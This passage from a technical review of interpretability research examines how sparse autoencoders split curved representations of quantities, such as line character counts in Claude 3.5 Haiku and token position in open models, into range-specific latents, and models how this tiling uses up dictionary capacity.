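A ReLU autoencoder cannot obtain all of this benefit. The sum of activations is smallest when each latent's output rises to a sharp peak at its own decoder direction and falls away on both sides, but a ReLU latent's output along a circle has a rounded peak. The two shapes match only with four latents, where each outputs the positive part of one coordinate. With more latents, the autoencoder has either some reconstruction error or a larger sum of activations, so the actual reductions are smaller than those in the table.

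### Training runs on one manifold at a time

Michaud and colleagues tested whether training finds these solutions. They trained many small autoencoders, each on points from a single artificial manifold, and recorded how the loss changed with the number of latents. The main runs used ReLU autoencoders with an L1 penalty (λ = 0.1). Each run had 12,000 steps of 2,048 points each.

In one set of runs, every point was at distance 1 from the origin, on either a circle or a hypersphere (the equivalent of a sphere's surface in other numbers of dimensions). On the circle, adding latents kept lowering the loss slightly until there were dozens of them. On hyperspheres of higher dimension, the loss kept falling slowly up to at least 10,000 latents. In six to eight dimensions, the slope that Michaud and colleagues measured implies that a hundred times as many latents lowered the loss by only about a fifth.

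In the other set of runs, the distance from the origin varied between 0.5 and 2. The loss stopped falling once there were about two latents per dimension, which would be four for a circle. Michaud and colleagues think the autoencoder had probably learned a set of axes, with one latent for each axis's positive direction and one for its negative direction. They repeated both sets of runs with JumpReLU autoencoders and a different sparsity penalty, and found the same difference between the two sets.

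This is the strongest evidence against the idea that splitting generally lowers the training loss. Michaud and colleagues think variation in distance is more realistic, because intensity varies in practice and earlier research found such variation in a language model's circular features. If most real manifolds vary in this way, a ReLU or JumpReLU autoencoder should represent each one with a small fixed set of latents.

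The encoder seems to cause the plateau. At radius r, exactly reconstructing a point midway between two decoder directions an angle δ apart takes activations that sum to r/cos(δ/2). This sum exceeds r by the same percentage at every radius, so closely spaced directions would still lower the L1 penalty if the encoder could use them properly. But a narrow ReLU or JumpReLU latent needs a threshold, which makes its range widen or vanish as the radius changes. Latents along the axes need no threshold and reconstruct all points exactly at every radius.

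A TopK encoder without biases selects the same latents at every radius, so it might still tile such a manifold. Michaud and colleagues did not train any TopK autoencoders. They also compared only a fixed radius with a fourfold range, so their runs don't show how much variation in radius stops the tiling. A manifold whose radius varies by a few per cent could behave like either case.

They are also unsure how an autoencoder would represent curves that "ripple" through many dimensions. Such a curve has only one degree of freedom, but using two latents for each dimension it passes through could take many latents. The autoencoder might instead find a solution that does not appear with circles and spheres.

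### Many manifolds at once

A real autoencoder has to represent many features with the same latents. Bhalla and colleagues built an artificial benchmark closer to this situation, with 48 manifolds in one 128-dimensional space. They used six versions each of eight shapes (circles, spheres, tori, Möbius strips, Swiss rolls, helices, flat disks and line segments) and gave every manifold its own randomly oriented subspace. They also centred each manifold and scaled it to the same average size so that larger manifolds wouldn't dominate the reconstruction error.

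Each test input was the sum of one point from each of four randomly chosen manifolds, plus a tiny amount of noise. Bhalla and colleagues trained TopK autoencoders with 512 latents on two million inputs and tried nine values of k from 3 to 25. Because they built the inputs themselves, they knew exactly what each manifold contributed to every input.

They then measured how well a few latents could account for each manifold. They chose the latents whose decoder directions best explained the manifold's contribution, ignored the rest, and calculated how much of the manifold's variation the chosen ones reconstructed. The number of chosen latents was close to the number of dimensions the manifold occupies, such as two for a circle or three for a sphere. A score near 1 would mean subspace capture.

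The scores peaked near k = 4. At lower k, unrelated manifolds shared latents, and no compact group of latents represented any one manifold. At higher k, many redundant latents were active for each point (dilution).

However, a peak at k = 4 cannot mean that the latents capture the manifolds completely. Each manifold occupies about 2.6 dimensions on average, so capturing all four exactly would normally take about ten active latents, and k = 4 allows only one per manifold. Bhalla and colleagues found a higher best value with another measurement. They grouped latents by how the activity of one depended on the activity of another, and these groups matched the true manifolds most clearly when k was between about 8 and 16. In both measurements, a large k leads to fragmentation.

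The TopK rule is a likely reason for the dilution. It doesn't penalize extra active latents, and it keeps k latents even when fewer would be enough. With k = 25, an input that needs ten latents has room for 15 more. Using these to reduce the error even slightly will lower the loss, even if they only fit a short stretch of a manifold that other latents already cover. Splitting can therefore occur under TopK even where an L0 penalty would outweigh the reduction in error.

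Bhalla and colleagues also prove that low reconstruction error implies subspace capture under two conditions. If a manifold lies in a k-dimensional subspace, the decoder must contain k directions that span that subspace, and the overlap between any two decoder directions must be less than 1/(2k − 1). The proof replaces the trained encoder with an idealised procedure that picks latents one by one.

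For a two-dimensional subspace, the theorem requires the absolute cosine between any two decoder directions to be no more than 1/3, so the directions must be at least about 70 degrees apart. Tiles 45 degrees apart have an absolute cosine of 0.71, and opposed latents have an absolute cosine of 1, so the theorem doesn't cover autoencoders that already contain tiles or opposed pairs. It gives a reason to expect capture if the decoder directions are suitable, but not to expect that training will find them.

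### Latents that are only on or off

One latent is enough for a ray because the latent's activation can take any positive value. If activations could only be 0 or 1, representing intensity would require splitting it across several latents.

If the three TopK latents from the earlier example, active below 2, between 2 and 4, and above 4, have binary activations, each can write the middle of its band, which is 1, 3 or 5. When the quantity is spread evenly from 0 to 6, their mean squared error is 1/3. A single binary latent that is always active can write only one value, so its error is at least 3. With binary activations, splitting a ray into bands therefore lowers the loss considerably, whereas ordinary TopK training discourages it.

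Nested latents could produce the same reconstructed values of 1, 3 and 5. If the decoder's constant is 1, one latent could add 2 when the quantity exceeds 2, and another could add a further 2 when it exceeds 4. This version uses two latents, with one active on average, but the constant is correct only if the quantity is always present.

Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability*, trained models with this restriction. Their models apply TopK and then replace every positive activation with 1. They wanted to stop the exact size of an activation from carrying information that people cannot interpret. Besides autoencoders, they trained transcoders, which predict the output of a language model component from its input. The transcoders' decoder directions could have any length, as bands on a ray would require.

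The binary versions had higher reconstruction error, and the language model's predictions got worse when the researchers replaced its activations with the reconstructions. The binary versions also had more latents that were active extremely often. In a transcoder for one layer of SmolLM2-135M, a small open language model, the most frequent binary latent was active on more than half of all tokens, while no latent in the continuous version was active on more than 10 per cent.

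On average, the binary latents were easier to interpret, but in the small model this advantage disappeared when Quirke and colleagues weighted each latent by how often it fired. They suspect that information previously held in weak activations had moved into the latents that fired very often, which had low interpretability scores.

Some latents in a nested set would also be active very often, because the one with the lowest threshold responds to almost the whole range. But Quirke and colleagues did not check whether any of their latents followed a continuous quantity, so it is unknown whether the training produced bands or nested thresholds. They suggest that future designs might combine binary and continuous latents, since some concepts are better expressed as continuous values.

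### Splitting without bands

Training can also favor many latents for a binary property, which has no range to divide. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, found this in GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model. They gave it sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", which should continue with "Mary". The model has to track whether the correct name came first or second in the sentence.

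Makelov and colleagues trained ReLU autoencoders with an L1 penalty on the model's activations for these sentences. In one attention head, the autoencoders repeatedly used ten or more latents to represent the order of the names. Each latent responded to a small group of sentences with the same order. The groups mostly did not overlap, and the researchers found no clear meaning in them. The latents were more similar across random starting points and training sets than chance would predict, so overfitting does not fully explain the split.

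To test whether such a result could come from the loss itself, Makelov and colleagues built a simple artificial case. The inputs came from two round clouds of points in 100 dimensions, with centres on opposite sides of the origin at a distance of 2. Each cloud had a variance of 1 in every dimension. The obvious solution has two latents, one pointing at each centre. With only two latents allowed, training found approximately this solution for λ between 1 and 3.

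They then compared the best version of the two-latent solution with a 1,000-latent autoencoder. Instead of training the larger one, they drew its encoder rows at random from a scaled copy of the same two clouds, gave the decoder the same directions, and adjusted the scale for each penalty weight. The larger autoencoder had a lower loss than the two-latent solution across the range of penalties tested. When they trained autoencoders with many latents, these also learned to use many of them.

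In the example, the average squared length of an input is 104, of which 4 comes from the distance to the centre and 100 from random variation. Two latents pointing at the centres can only affect the reconstruction along the line between them, so extra latents lower the loss by fitting some of the variation in the other 99 dimensions. Each extra latent responds to points that happen to lie in a similar direction within a cloud.

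Real activations are less random than this, but the remaining variation within a category can favor extra latents in the same way. These latents divide the variation that accompanies the property. The order of the two names has only two values, so none of the ten or more latents could correspond to a band of its values.

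## Position, count and other quantities in language models

The most thoroughly measured range-specific latents in a language model are those for the character count in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model represents the count along a curve, which in theory is necessary for a ReLU or JumpReLU encoder to produce such latents. Open models have similar latents for position in a line or a text. The evidence for other quantities is weaker, and it is often unclear whether the model represents them along a straight line or a curve.

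### Character counts in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Gurnee and colleagues made their test data by removing every line break from ordinary prose and inserting new ones at a fixed maximum width. They used 28 widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line of a passage, the model predicts the breaks with high probability at every width.

A token's character count is the number of characters since the last line break, including the token's own. The crosscoder has 10 million latents, and the researchers computed the mean activation of each one at each count. Ten latents had smooth tuning curves that varied strongly with the count. Each one's activation rises and falls over its own range of counts, and two are active for most counts. The ranges get wider as the count increases, much as people and other animals distinguish large numbers less finely than small ones.

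The crosscoder's encoder is a linear map followed by a ReLU or JumpReLU. If the counts lay along a straight line, no latent could be active only over a band in the middle of it, so the bands are evidence of a curve. Gurnee and colleagues looked for the curve directly by averaging the model's layer 2 activation vectors for each count from 1 to 150 and applying principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the perpendicular directions along which a set of points varies most. Six components captured 95 per cent of the variance among the 150 means, whereas a straight line would need only one. In the first three components, the means trace a twisting curve that looks like a helix.

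The ten latents alone can rebuild most of this curve. Their average reconstructions stayed close to the true mean activations, with slight kinks near the decoder directions. Between the kinks, the two or three active latents blend into one another, which lets ten latents represent 150 counts.

A linear probe trained on the activations after layer 1 predicts the count with an R² of 0.985, so it accounts for 98.5 per cent of the variance in the count. As with the arc of Modell and colleagues, a linear probe could predict the count this well even if the count lies on a curve rather than a straight line. The curve only has to advance steadily along one direction, as a helix does along its axis.

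Gurnee and colleagues also trained a classifier with one output for each of the 150 character counts. Its typical error was about five characters, so the language model's own count seems somewhat imprecise, which is consistent with wide, overlapping bands.

Two experiments tested whether the model uses the curve. In the first, the researchers removed the subspace containing the curve from the activations at one early layer. This made the model's predictions much worse when the next token was a line break, but changed them little otherwise. In the second, they used a prompt whose last word ended at character 42 and whose next word, "aluminum", did not fit on the line. At three early layers and the last two tokens, they subtracted the mean vector for the original count and added the mean vector for another count. Doing this only within the six-dimensional subspace was enough to change whether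 the model broke the line.

These experiments show that the model relies on the count subspace. The researchers changed the position on the curve, not individual latents, so the results do not show whether the model also relies on the division into ten bands.

### Why a model might bend a count

Gurnee and colleagues argue that a straight line would give the model too little resolution. Suppose that, because of noise, the model can distinguish neighbouring counts only if they are at least δ apart. If counts 1 to 150 are spaced δ apart along a ray, with count 1 at distance δ from the origin, count 150 is at distance 150δ. The model would have to handle vectors of very different lengths or accept a smaller spacing. If the counts are instead spaced δ apart around a circle centred on the origin, every vector is only about 24δ long. A curve that bends through more dimensions can fit them within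 an even smaller radius.

Normalisation makes a straight line a worse way to represent a count. If the line is a ray from the origin, normalisation gives every count the same vector, which erases the count. Any other line becomes an arc of less than 180 degrees, with the values near its ends crowded together.

If 150 evenly spaced counts lie on a straight line, with the middle of the range closest to the origin, the angle between the last two is at most about 0.4 degrees, depending on the line's distance from the origin. If the counts are evenly spaced around a circle centred on the origin, all neighbours are 2.4 degrees apart. The model's error of about five characters suggests that it doesn't fully separate neighbouring counts, but the circle has the same advantage at any spacing.

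If this argument is right, quantities with fewer values to distinguish should need less curvature. Two other counts in the same model fit this prediction. For the number of characters remaining in the line, Gurnee and colleagues found that two components held 92 per cent of the variance in the relevant attention output for values below 40. Near the end of the model, where they compared the characters remaining with the length of the next token for values from 1 to 15, both counts were only moderately curved.

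Curvature also helps the model compare two counts. To detect the end of a line, an attention head compares the current count with the line width by multiplying a vector for one by a vector for the other. If both vectors lie on curves, a linear map can rotate one curve against the other so that the product is highest when the count is slightly below the width. If each were a single number, the product would grow with both and have no peak where they match. Gurnee and colleagues found several heads that rotate the curves this way, each with a different offset.

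Each of the important attention heads in the first layer writes its output along what looks like a ray, and these outputs add up to the curve. The crosscoder reads the residual stream, which already contains the sum. An autoencoder trained on the output of one such head would receive something much closer to a straight line, so theory gives little reason to expect it to form bands.

Chaudhari, in *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers*, tracked how such a curve formed in a small model trained only to predict line breaks at a fixed width. The curve appeared abruptly, just as the model began to predict breaks accurately. Removing the count subspace had no effect early in training but did more damage as the curve took shape. This supports the view that the curve develops because the task requires it.

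Other curves may instead come from symmetry in the training text, as *Symmetries in language statistics shape the geometry of model representations* proposes. How often two months appear near each other depends only on the interval between them, and the paper proves that this kind of regularity produces the simple shapes seen in word-embedding models, such as a circle of months. This could explain the curved representations of months and years without any need for resolution. It applies less directly to character counts, which a model has to compute because the text does not state them.

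### Dictionary size and line width

Michaud and colleagues suggested that a larger autoencoder might keep dividing a curve into finer bands. Gurnee and colleagues checked this by comparing crosscoders of three sizes. The count latents had very similar bands in all three, including the gradual widening, so they concluded that the splitting does not continue indefinitely in this case. They call the division "in some sense canonical" and suggest that the start of the line anchors it, because the count cannot go any lower.

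This is good evidence that the bands do not simply shrink as the dictionary grows. But it covers one quantity in one model, and the same appendix describes another way for the number of latents to increase. Three latents appear to cover the same band, from roughly 20 to 45 characters, when their activity is averaged over line widths. One is active at all line widths, another responds more strongly on long lines, and the third responds more strongly near the end of the line. A dictionary can therefore use more latents for a count without making any band narrower.

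The same model has several other families of range-specific latents. In one family, active on line-break tokens, each latent covers a range of line widths. Others respond to particular rows or columns of a table. In the first layer, overlapping latents respond to short, medium and long words, although some common tokens activate none of them. The researchers suspect that latents for those individual tokens have absorbed the length information.

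The representations of all these quantities appear to be curved too. The average embedding vectors for tokens of different lengths form a roughly circular pattern that also oscillates in a third direction. For row and column numbers, the directions of probes trained separately for each value trace a curve like the seam of a baseball.

### Position in a line in open models

T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) repeated much of this work on models with public weights. T-Tech used 1,000 web documents wrapped at 150 characters and trained a linear probe at every layer of each model to predict the number of characters since the last line break. The table gives the layer where the probe did best and the share of the mean vectors' variance that the first three components explain there.

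| Model | Best layer | Probe R² | First three components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 11 | 0.868 | 93.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 5 | 0.852 | 95.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5 | 0.791 | 97.1% |
| Pythia-160m | 3 | 0.744 | 95.4% |
| Pythia-410m | 6 | 0.724 | 97.4% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 18 | 0.491 | 98.2% |
| GPT-2 | 6 | 0.363 | 78.8% |

The representation is curved in these models as well. In Llama 3.1 8B, the mean vectors turn in a consistent direction in the plane of the first two components for 99.2 per cent of steps between positions. In GPT-2, they do so for only 57.7 per cent, which is not much above chance.

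The models also differ in how well they predict line breaks, and size does not explain the difference. GPT-2 XL, with about 1.5 billion parameters, was correct 19.7 per cent of the time, compared with 63.8 per cent for the much smaller Pythia-410m. T-Tech suspects that the training data matters more, especially how much text with fixed line widths it contains. Gemma 3 models were correct 64 to 75 per cent of the time, although the linear probe did poorly on Gemma-3-4B, so poor results from a linear probe are not good evidence that a model lacks the count.

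T-Tech looked for position-dependent latents in existing autoencoders for Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma-2-9B and GPT-2. It calculated each latent's mean activation at every position and ranked the latents by how much this mean varied. Ranking by correlation with position would have missed many position-dependent latents, because a latent that is active only in the middle of the range can be almost uncorrelated with position.

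Among the top 20 latents in each model, the peaks spanned almost the whole range from position 0 to 149. One Llama latent peaked near position 62 and one Gemma latent near 69, with activity declining on either side of each peak. Latents in GPT-2 had less regular curves, with more activity near the ends of the range. T-Tech also found that automatically generated labels for these latents often missed their relation to position.

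For Llama and Gemma, T-Tech projected the mean activation vectors onto the space spanned by the selected latents. The projected curve almost matched the original in the first five components, which shows that the decoder directions span most of the curve. This test is weaker than the one by Gurnee and colleagues, who rebuilt the curve from the latents' actual activations.

Using a single line width also makes it impossible to tell whether a latent tracks the distance from the start of the line or the distance to its end. If every line has a limit of 150 characters, a token at position 60 always has 90 characters left. Gurnee and colleagues could separate the two because they varied the width. T-Tech's results establish that open models have latents with bands over line position, but not which of the two distances each latent tracks.

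### Token position in GPT-2

GPT-2 Small provides an earlier and simpler case. The input to its first layer is the sum of two vectors, one for the token and one for the token's position in the text. Both vectors are fixed after training, so one can compute every possible input to an autoencoder applied to this sum.

An autoencoder from 2024 with 24,576 latents, trained on the first 128 positions, has about 50 latents that respond to position. They are almost entirely separate from the latents that respond to particular tokens. Before the ReLU, each positional latent's value is roughly a sine wave in position. It rises above zero only once within the 128 positions, so the latent is active over a single band of positions.

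The first few positions each have their own latent, or sometimes several, while later positions share latents with their neighbours. This matches the spacing of the position vectors, which are farther apart at the start of the text. Gurnee and colleagues note that GPT-2's position vectors form a rippled spiral or helix, so position is another quantity represented along a curve.

Beyond position 128, latents that were active only in one early band of positions become active again, because training did not keep them inactive there. Whether a latent has one band can therefore depend on the range of positions tested. A flat boundary can cross a long, winding curve many times, and training only constrains the crossings on the part of the curve it covered.

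### Brackets, indentation, tables and number size

*Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models* (Bassi and Tomar, 2026) looked for similar structure in four other tasks: the nesting depth of brackets (0 to 10), the indentation level of Python code (0 to 5), the position of a cell in a table (rows 0 to 14 and columns 0 to 8), and the size of numbers in ordinary text. It grouped the numbers by powers of ten, so 20 and 90 are in one group and 200 is in the next.

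They tested Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-4B, but only the Gemma models had existing autoencoders. For each task they ranked latents by how much their mean activation varied across values and took the top 20. They called a latent selective if its highest mean activation was more than three times its average, and monotonic if its tuning curve mostly rose or mostly fell. The table gives the counts at the layer with the most selective latents.

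| Task | Gemma-2-2B selective | Gemma-2-2B monotonic | Gemma-2-9B selective | Gemma-2-9B monotonic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bracket depth | 15 | 4 | 9 | 5 |
| Indentation | 7 | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| Table rows | 8 | 2 | 10 | 1 |
| Number size | 12 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

A latent can count as selective without having a band in the interior of the range. For example, a latent that is off up to bracket depth 8 and outputs 1 at depth 9 and 2 at depth 10 counts as selective because its peak is about seven times its average. A ReLU latent can produce these outputs even when depth is represented along a straight line. Conversely, a latent that is equally active at four of the 11 depths and off at the others does not count as selective, even if the four depths form a band, because its peak is only 2.75 times its average. The test is harder to pass for quantities with fewer values. With six levels of indentation,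 a latent that is equally active at two levels has a peak exactly 3 times its average and fails.

Bassi and Tomar describe bracket depth as the clearest case of tiling, but their own measurements give reasons to doubt this. The mean activation vectors for depths 2 to 10 point in almost the same direction, and depth 0 is far from the rest. One component accounts for more than 90 per cent of the variance, but most of that may be the difference between being inside and outside brackets. Of the three latents they plot as examples, one detects depth 0, one rises with depth and one peaks at the greatest depth, so none is specific to a range of intermediate depths.

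The probe for bracket depth was also unreliable. It was at least 99 per cent accurate on its training data but only 53 to 57 per cent on new data, compared with 9 per cent for random guessing. Bassi and Tomar think it had partly learned which bracket characters tend to appear at which depth. On this evidence, bracket depth is not a clear example of either a continuous curve or a set of bands.

Table columns look more promising, because probes were at least 98 per cent accurate on new data and one component again held more than 90 per cent of the variance. But the counts of selective and monotonic latents leave out columns, so they do not show whether any latent responds only to the middle columns.

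In the Gemma models, the first component explained only about half the variance for indentation. Reaching 90 per cent took two or three components for indentation and three or four for table rows, so neither quantity lies on a single straight line, at least in these models. The latents for both mostly distinguished the first value, such as no indentation or the top row, from all the others. There is less evidence that they divide the rest of the range into ordered bands.

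In the middle layers of Qwen3-4B, one component held almost all the variance for both indentation and rows. The values may lie along a straight line, but the same result could arise if one value lay far from all the others, as with bracket depth 0. Bassi and Tomar had no autoencoder for that model, so they could not check how latents would divide either quantity.

Number size was the clearest failure. Many latents were selective, but their tuning curves were erratic and none was monotonic. The mean vectors needed four or five components and showed no clear order. This may be because models organise numbers differently. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers and Why You Should Care* reports that different families of language models give numbers very similar wave-like embeddings. If latents follow those waves, grouping numbers by powers of ten would mix many values that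 activate different latents.

Bassi and Tomar also tested whether the main directions of variation carry information about each quantity. They replaced a token's coordinates along the top three directions with those of a token with a different value. Probe accuracy fell sharply, while the same change along random directions usually had almost no effect. This confirms that a probe can find the information in the top three directions but, unlike the experiments on Claude 3.5 Haiku, does not test whether the model uses it.

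### Temperature, age, years and properties of sentences

Bhalla and colleagues tested a wider range of quantities in Llama 3.1 8B. They used short prompts that differed only in a temperature, an age or a year, such as "They are 40 years old." They also used 1,000 sentences rated for formality and 5,000 sentences of different lengths. For every input, they recorded the layer 19 activation vector at the last token.

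They list years as a helix and the other four quantities as lines. But they don't report how straight the lines are, and elsewhere they describe the shapes they found as curved. "Line" may mean only that the values run from one end to the other without closing into a circle.

PCA cannot easily show whether a representation curves enough for bands to form, because a gentle curve can look almost straight. An autoencoder with an L0 penalty can lower its loss by splitting a 45-degree arc of a circle centred on the origin, yet if the values are evenly spread along that arc, the first principal component holds 99 per cent of the variance. For a 120-degree arc, it still holds 93 per cent. A large first component therefore does not rule out enough curvature for bands to form, either here or in the table columns of Bassi and Tomar.

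Bhalla and colleagues also tested whether these shapes affect the model's output. They moved the activation vector step by step from the average for one range of values to the average for the next. For temperature, this smoothly changed the probabilities of words such as "freezing", "chilly" and "hot". The model therefore seems to use temperature as a continuous quantity, whatever the exact shape of its representation.

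They then trained L1, JumpReLU, TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka autoencoders. A Matryoshka autoencoder arranges its latents in nested groups, so that the smallest group has to give a rough reconstruction and the larger ones add detail. Each autoencoder had 32,768 or 65,536 latents, and the main analysis used only autoencoders that explained more than 85 per cent of the variance in the activations.

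For calendar years, the ten most relevant latents in each autoencoder had smooth, overlapping tuning curves, but many of them were not limited to a single range. Some responded to the last digit of the year and so became active once every ten years, while others carried information about the decade.

A half-space can produce such periodic latents on a helix. If the flat boundary runs parallel to the axis, the latent is active on one side of every turn. Tokenization could be a simpler explanation. Llama 3.1 splits a four-digit year into a token for the first three digits and a token for the last one. The researchers recorded the activation at the last token, so a latent that seems to follow the position within a decade may just respond to the last digit.

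Bhalla and colleagues describe the latents for sentence length as having mixed selectivity, meaning that they did not divide the range of lengths cleanly. Adding latents to the reconstruction one at a time covered the range piece by piece.

Bhalla and colleagues tested for subspace capture by repeating the measurement from their artificial benchmark, adding latents one at a time. If an autoencoder had captured a curve that occupies three dimensions, about three latents should have been enough to reconstruct it. But the reconstruction kept improving well beyond that number before levelling off, which they interpret as dilution.

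The result is good evidence against compact capture in general, but weaker evidence about any one quantity. The published curve averages over all the quantities and designs, so it cannot show whether temperature behaves differently from years, or whether the quantities listed as lines need fewer latents. The sentences in the formality and sentence-length data also differ in topic, vocabulary and much else, so some of the extra latents may represent those differences rather than formality or length.

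Bhalla and colleagues also compared the latents learned by different autoencoders. The decoder directions matched poorly across autoencoders, but the activations matched well on inputs from a single manifold. Different autoencoders therefore seem to use different individual latents to preserve the same order and distances. This does not contradict the stable bands in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which were compared across dictionaries of different sizes, not different designs.

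### No clear case on a straight direction

No published study appears to show a latent that is active only in a band in the middle of a quantity's range when that quantity is known to lie along a straight direction. The clearest bands are for character count, line position and GPT-2's token position, which all lie on curves. Temperature, age, formality and sentence length might lie along straight directions, but nobody has established that they do.

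The representations of some other quantities appear close to straight. *Emergent Ordinal Geometry in Transformers Trained on Local Comparisons* (2026) examined ordered words in a large pretrained model. Words for size were the most clearly ordered along one of the main components, running from words for very small things to "enormous" and "gigantic". But a gentle arc would produce much the same order along a component, and the study did not examine how an autoencoder represents these words.

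According to *Binding Phoneme Identity to Position in Neural Models and the Human Brain* (2026), a neural model stores the position of each speech sound in a word partly by shortening the sound's vector and partly by rotating it. A description that included the rotation was more accurate than one based on length alone. The representation may therefore not be an exact ray, even when a model uses vector length to store a position.

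## How many latents one quantity can take from the rest

An autoencoder has a fixed number of latents, so a latent that covers part of a curve cannot represent anything else. If adding another latent to a common quantity lowers the loss more than learning a rare feature would, the autoencoder doesn't learn the rare feature. A large autoencoder could then represent far fewer features than it has latents.

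### The allocation model

Michaud and colleagues worked out how large this gap could become. They adapted a model from Brill (2024), in *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution*, which describes how a neural network divides its capacity among separate clusters of data. In their version, latents are the capacity and features are the clusters. It makes three assumptions:

- Each latent is active only when one particular feature is present.
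- The latent's decoder direction lies in the subspace that the feature occupies.
- The subspaces of different features are at right angles to one another.

The loss on an input is then the sum of the losses that its features would cause separately. Let pᵢ be the fraction of inputs on which feature i is present, and let Lᵢ(nᵢ) be the average loss on that feature when it has nᵢ latents. The expected loss is

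p₁L₁(n₁) + p₂L₂(n₂) + …

and training amounts to choosing the numbers nᵢ, which must add up to the total number of latents, N. Michaud and colleagues accept that real autoencoders violate these assumptions. Under superposition, for example, the features cannot all be at right angles.

The simplest case is a binary feature of intensity 1. It contributes a loss of 1 if it has no latent and λ if it has one, so its first latent reduces the loss by pᵢ(1 − λ) and any others don't reduce it further. If all features are like this, the best solution is one latent for each of the N most common features, so the number of latents equals the number of features learned.

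On a manifold, extra latents can keep lowering the loss. Suppose that L(n) = n^(−β) for every feature, where a small β means that the loss falls slowly. One more latent on feature i then saves about βpᵢnᵢ^(−(1+β)). In the best allocation this saving is the same for every feature that has latents, because otherwise moving a latent from one feature to another would lower the loss. It follows that

nᵢ ∝ pᵢ^(1/(1+β))

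With β = 0.05, a feature that is ten times as common gets about nine times as many latents.

The model also assumes that a feature's frequency falls as a power of its rank. If the features are numbered from most to least common, pᵢ ∝ i^(−(1+α)), so nᵢ ∝ i^(−γ) with γ = (1+α)/(1+β). The outcome as the autoencoder grows depends on whether α or β is larger.

If α is below β, γ is less than 1 and the allocations fall slowly with rank, so the less common features together keep a large share of the latents. The number of features found then grows in proportion to N, and the loss falls as N^(−α).

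If β is below α, γ is greater than 1. The allocations fall so quickly that the few most common features hold most of the latents, however many there are. Each feature's allocation grows in proportion to N, so nᵢ ∝ N·i^(−γ). The rarest feature found has about one latent, and setting nᵢ = 1 shows that the number of features found grows only as

N^((1+β)/(1+α))

while the loss falls as N^(−β). With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05 the exponent is 0.7, so ten times as many latents find about five times as many features.

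A single manifold is enough to cause this. Michaud and colleagues simulated a case with α = 0.5 in which only the most common feature was a manifold and the rest were binary. When β was much smaller than α, 100 million latents covered only 3 million features. The equal-savings condition gives nearly the same figure for β = 0.05. The table shows this case at three sizes, alongside the result of Brill's formula for when every feature is a manifold.

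| Latents | Features found, one manifold | Features found, all manifolds |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3,500 | 370 |
| 1 million | 108,000 | 8,900 |
| 100 million | 2.9 million | 220,000 |

The change between regimes is gradual. If every feature is a manifold and α and β are equal, Brill's formula gives about 6.4 million features for 100 million latents.

### One more tile or one more feature

In the earlier example of a 45-degree arc, with an L0 penalty and λ = 0.1, a third tile lowers the mean loss on the arc by 0.007. If the quantity is present on 10 per cent of tokens, the average reduction over all tokens is 0.0007. A latent for a new binary feature present on a fraction p of tokens lowers the average loss by 0.9p. The third tile therefore lowers the loss more when p is below about 0.0008, or 1 token in 1,300.

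| Tile added | Average saving per token | Frequency of an equally valuable feature |
|---|---|---|
| Second | 0.0037 | 1 token in 240 |
| Third | 0.0007 | 1 token in 1,300 |
| Fourth | 0.0002 | 1 token in 3,600 |
| Tenth | 0.00001 | 1 token in 75,000 |

The arc takes latents from rare features, but it does not keep taking them at the simulation's rate. With n latents, its reconstruction error falls as 1/n². The rest of its loss is a fixed penalty for one active latent, which doesn't affect where the next latent should go, so a curve behaves as if β were 2. Even if the autoencoder had already learned every feature that occurs on more than one token in a million, the arc would get only about 22 latents, and a full circle about 90.

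Manifolds with more dimensions can take more of the dictionary's latents. In Brill's model, β is a constant divided by the manifold's dimension, and that constant is at least 2 for a piecewise-constant approximation. With a value of 2, β would be 1 on a surface and 0.5 on a four-dimensional manifold. If α is 0.5, a manifold therefore needs more than four dimensions to take most of the dictionary. A character count alone should not do this, but a count that varies jointly with several other quantities might.

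### Estimates of α and β

The value β = 0.05 comes from the training runs on hyperspheres in six to eight dimensions. Michaud and colleagues measured the slope between 100 and 10,000 latents, but the simulation places about 97 million on one manifold. They also found a plateau when distance from the origin varied. That plateau would make β effectively infinite, and they think it is probably the strongest argument against runaway tiling.

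To estimate α, they sorted the latents of Gemma Scope autoencoders by how often each was active. Between the 100th and the 10,000th latent, the slope of frequency against rank was −0.74 in an autoencoder with 16,000 latents and −0.57 in one with 32,000. They concluded that α would be about 0.5 to 0.7 if each latent matched one feature.

This does not follow from their definition. If pᵢ ∝ i^(−(1+α)), the slope is −(1+α), so the measurements give α = −0.26 and α = −0.43. The published range would be right only if the exponent were α instead of 1+α. A negative α is always below β, which would put these autoencoders in the regime where the number of features grows as fast as the number of latents. But the model requires a positive α, and with a slope this shallow the sum of the frequencies would grow without limit as more features were included, so the power law cannot hold for an unlimited number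 of features. Michaud and colleagues also note that tiling and absorption change how often latents fire, so latent frequencies are a poor guide to feature frequencies.

Michaud and colleagues also suggest a "highly speculative" way to estimate α from how quickly language models improve with size. If a model's features are the units it learns as it grows, α would be about 0.07 or 0.34, the published exponents for that improvement. If α is 0.07, even β = 0.05 would be close to the boundary between the two regimes.

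The loss of real autoencoders can't settle the question either, because the model predicts an exponent equal to the smaller of α and β. An exponent of 0.18 could mean that α is 0.18 and β is larger, or that β is 0.18 and α is larger. Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) fitted this exponent at every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B in *The Geometric Wall*, using 844 Gemma Scope autoencoders. About five-sixths of the way through each model, the exponent was within roughly 0.03 of the 0.181 that Gao and colleagues had reported for GPT-4 at the same relative depth.

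Zaher and colleagues found that the exponent varied with the geometry of the activations. For layers left out of the fit, geometry predicted the exponent better than depth did. They also trained TopK autoencoders on 150 artificial manifolds. Among those with at least seven dimensions, dimension alone explained 82 per cent of the variation in how quickly error fell with dictionary size, while curvature alone explained 9 per cent. Error can therefore keep falling as the dictionary grows because the autoencoder fits a manifold more closely, without representing any new features. The experiment included no rare features that also needed latents, so it does not show how a real autoencoder divides its latents.

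### Signs of runaway tiling in trained autoencoders

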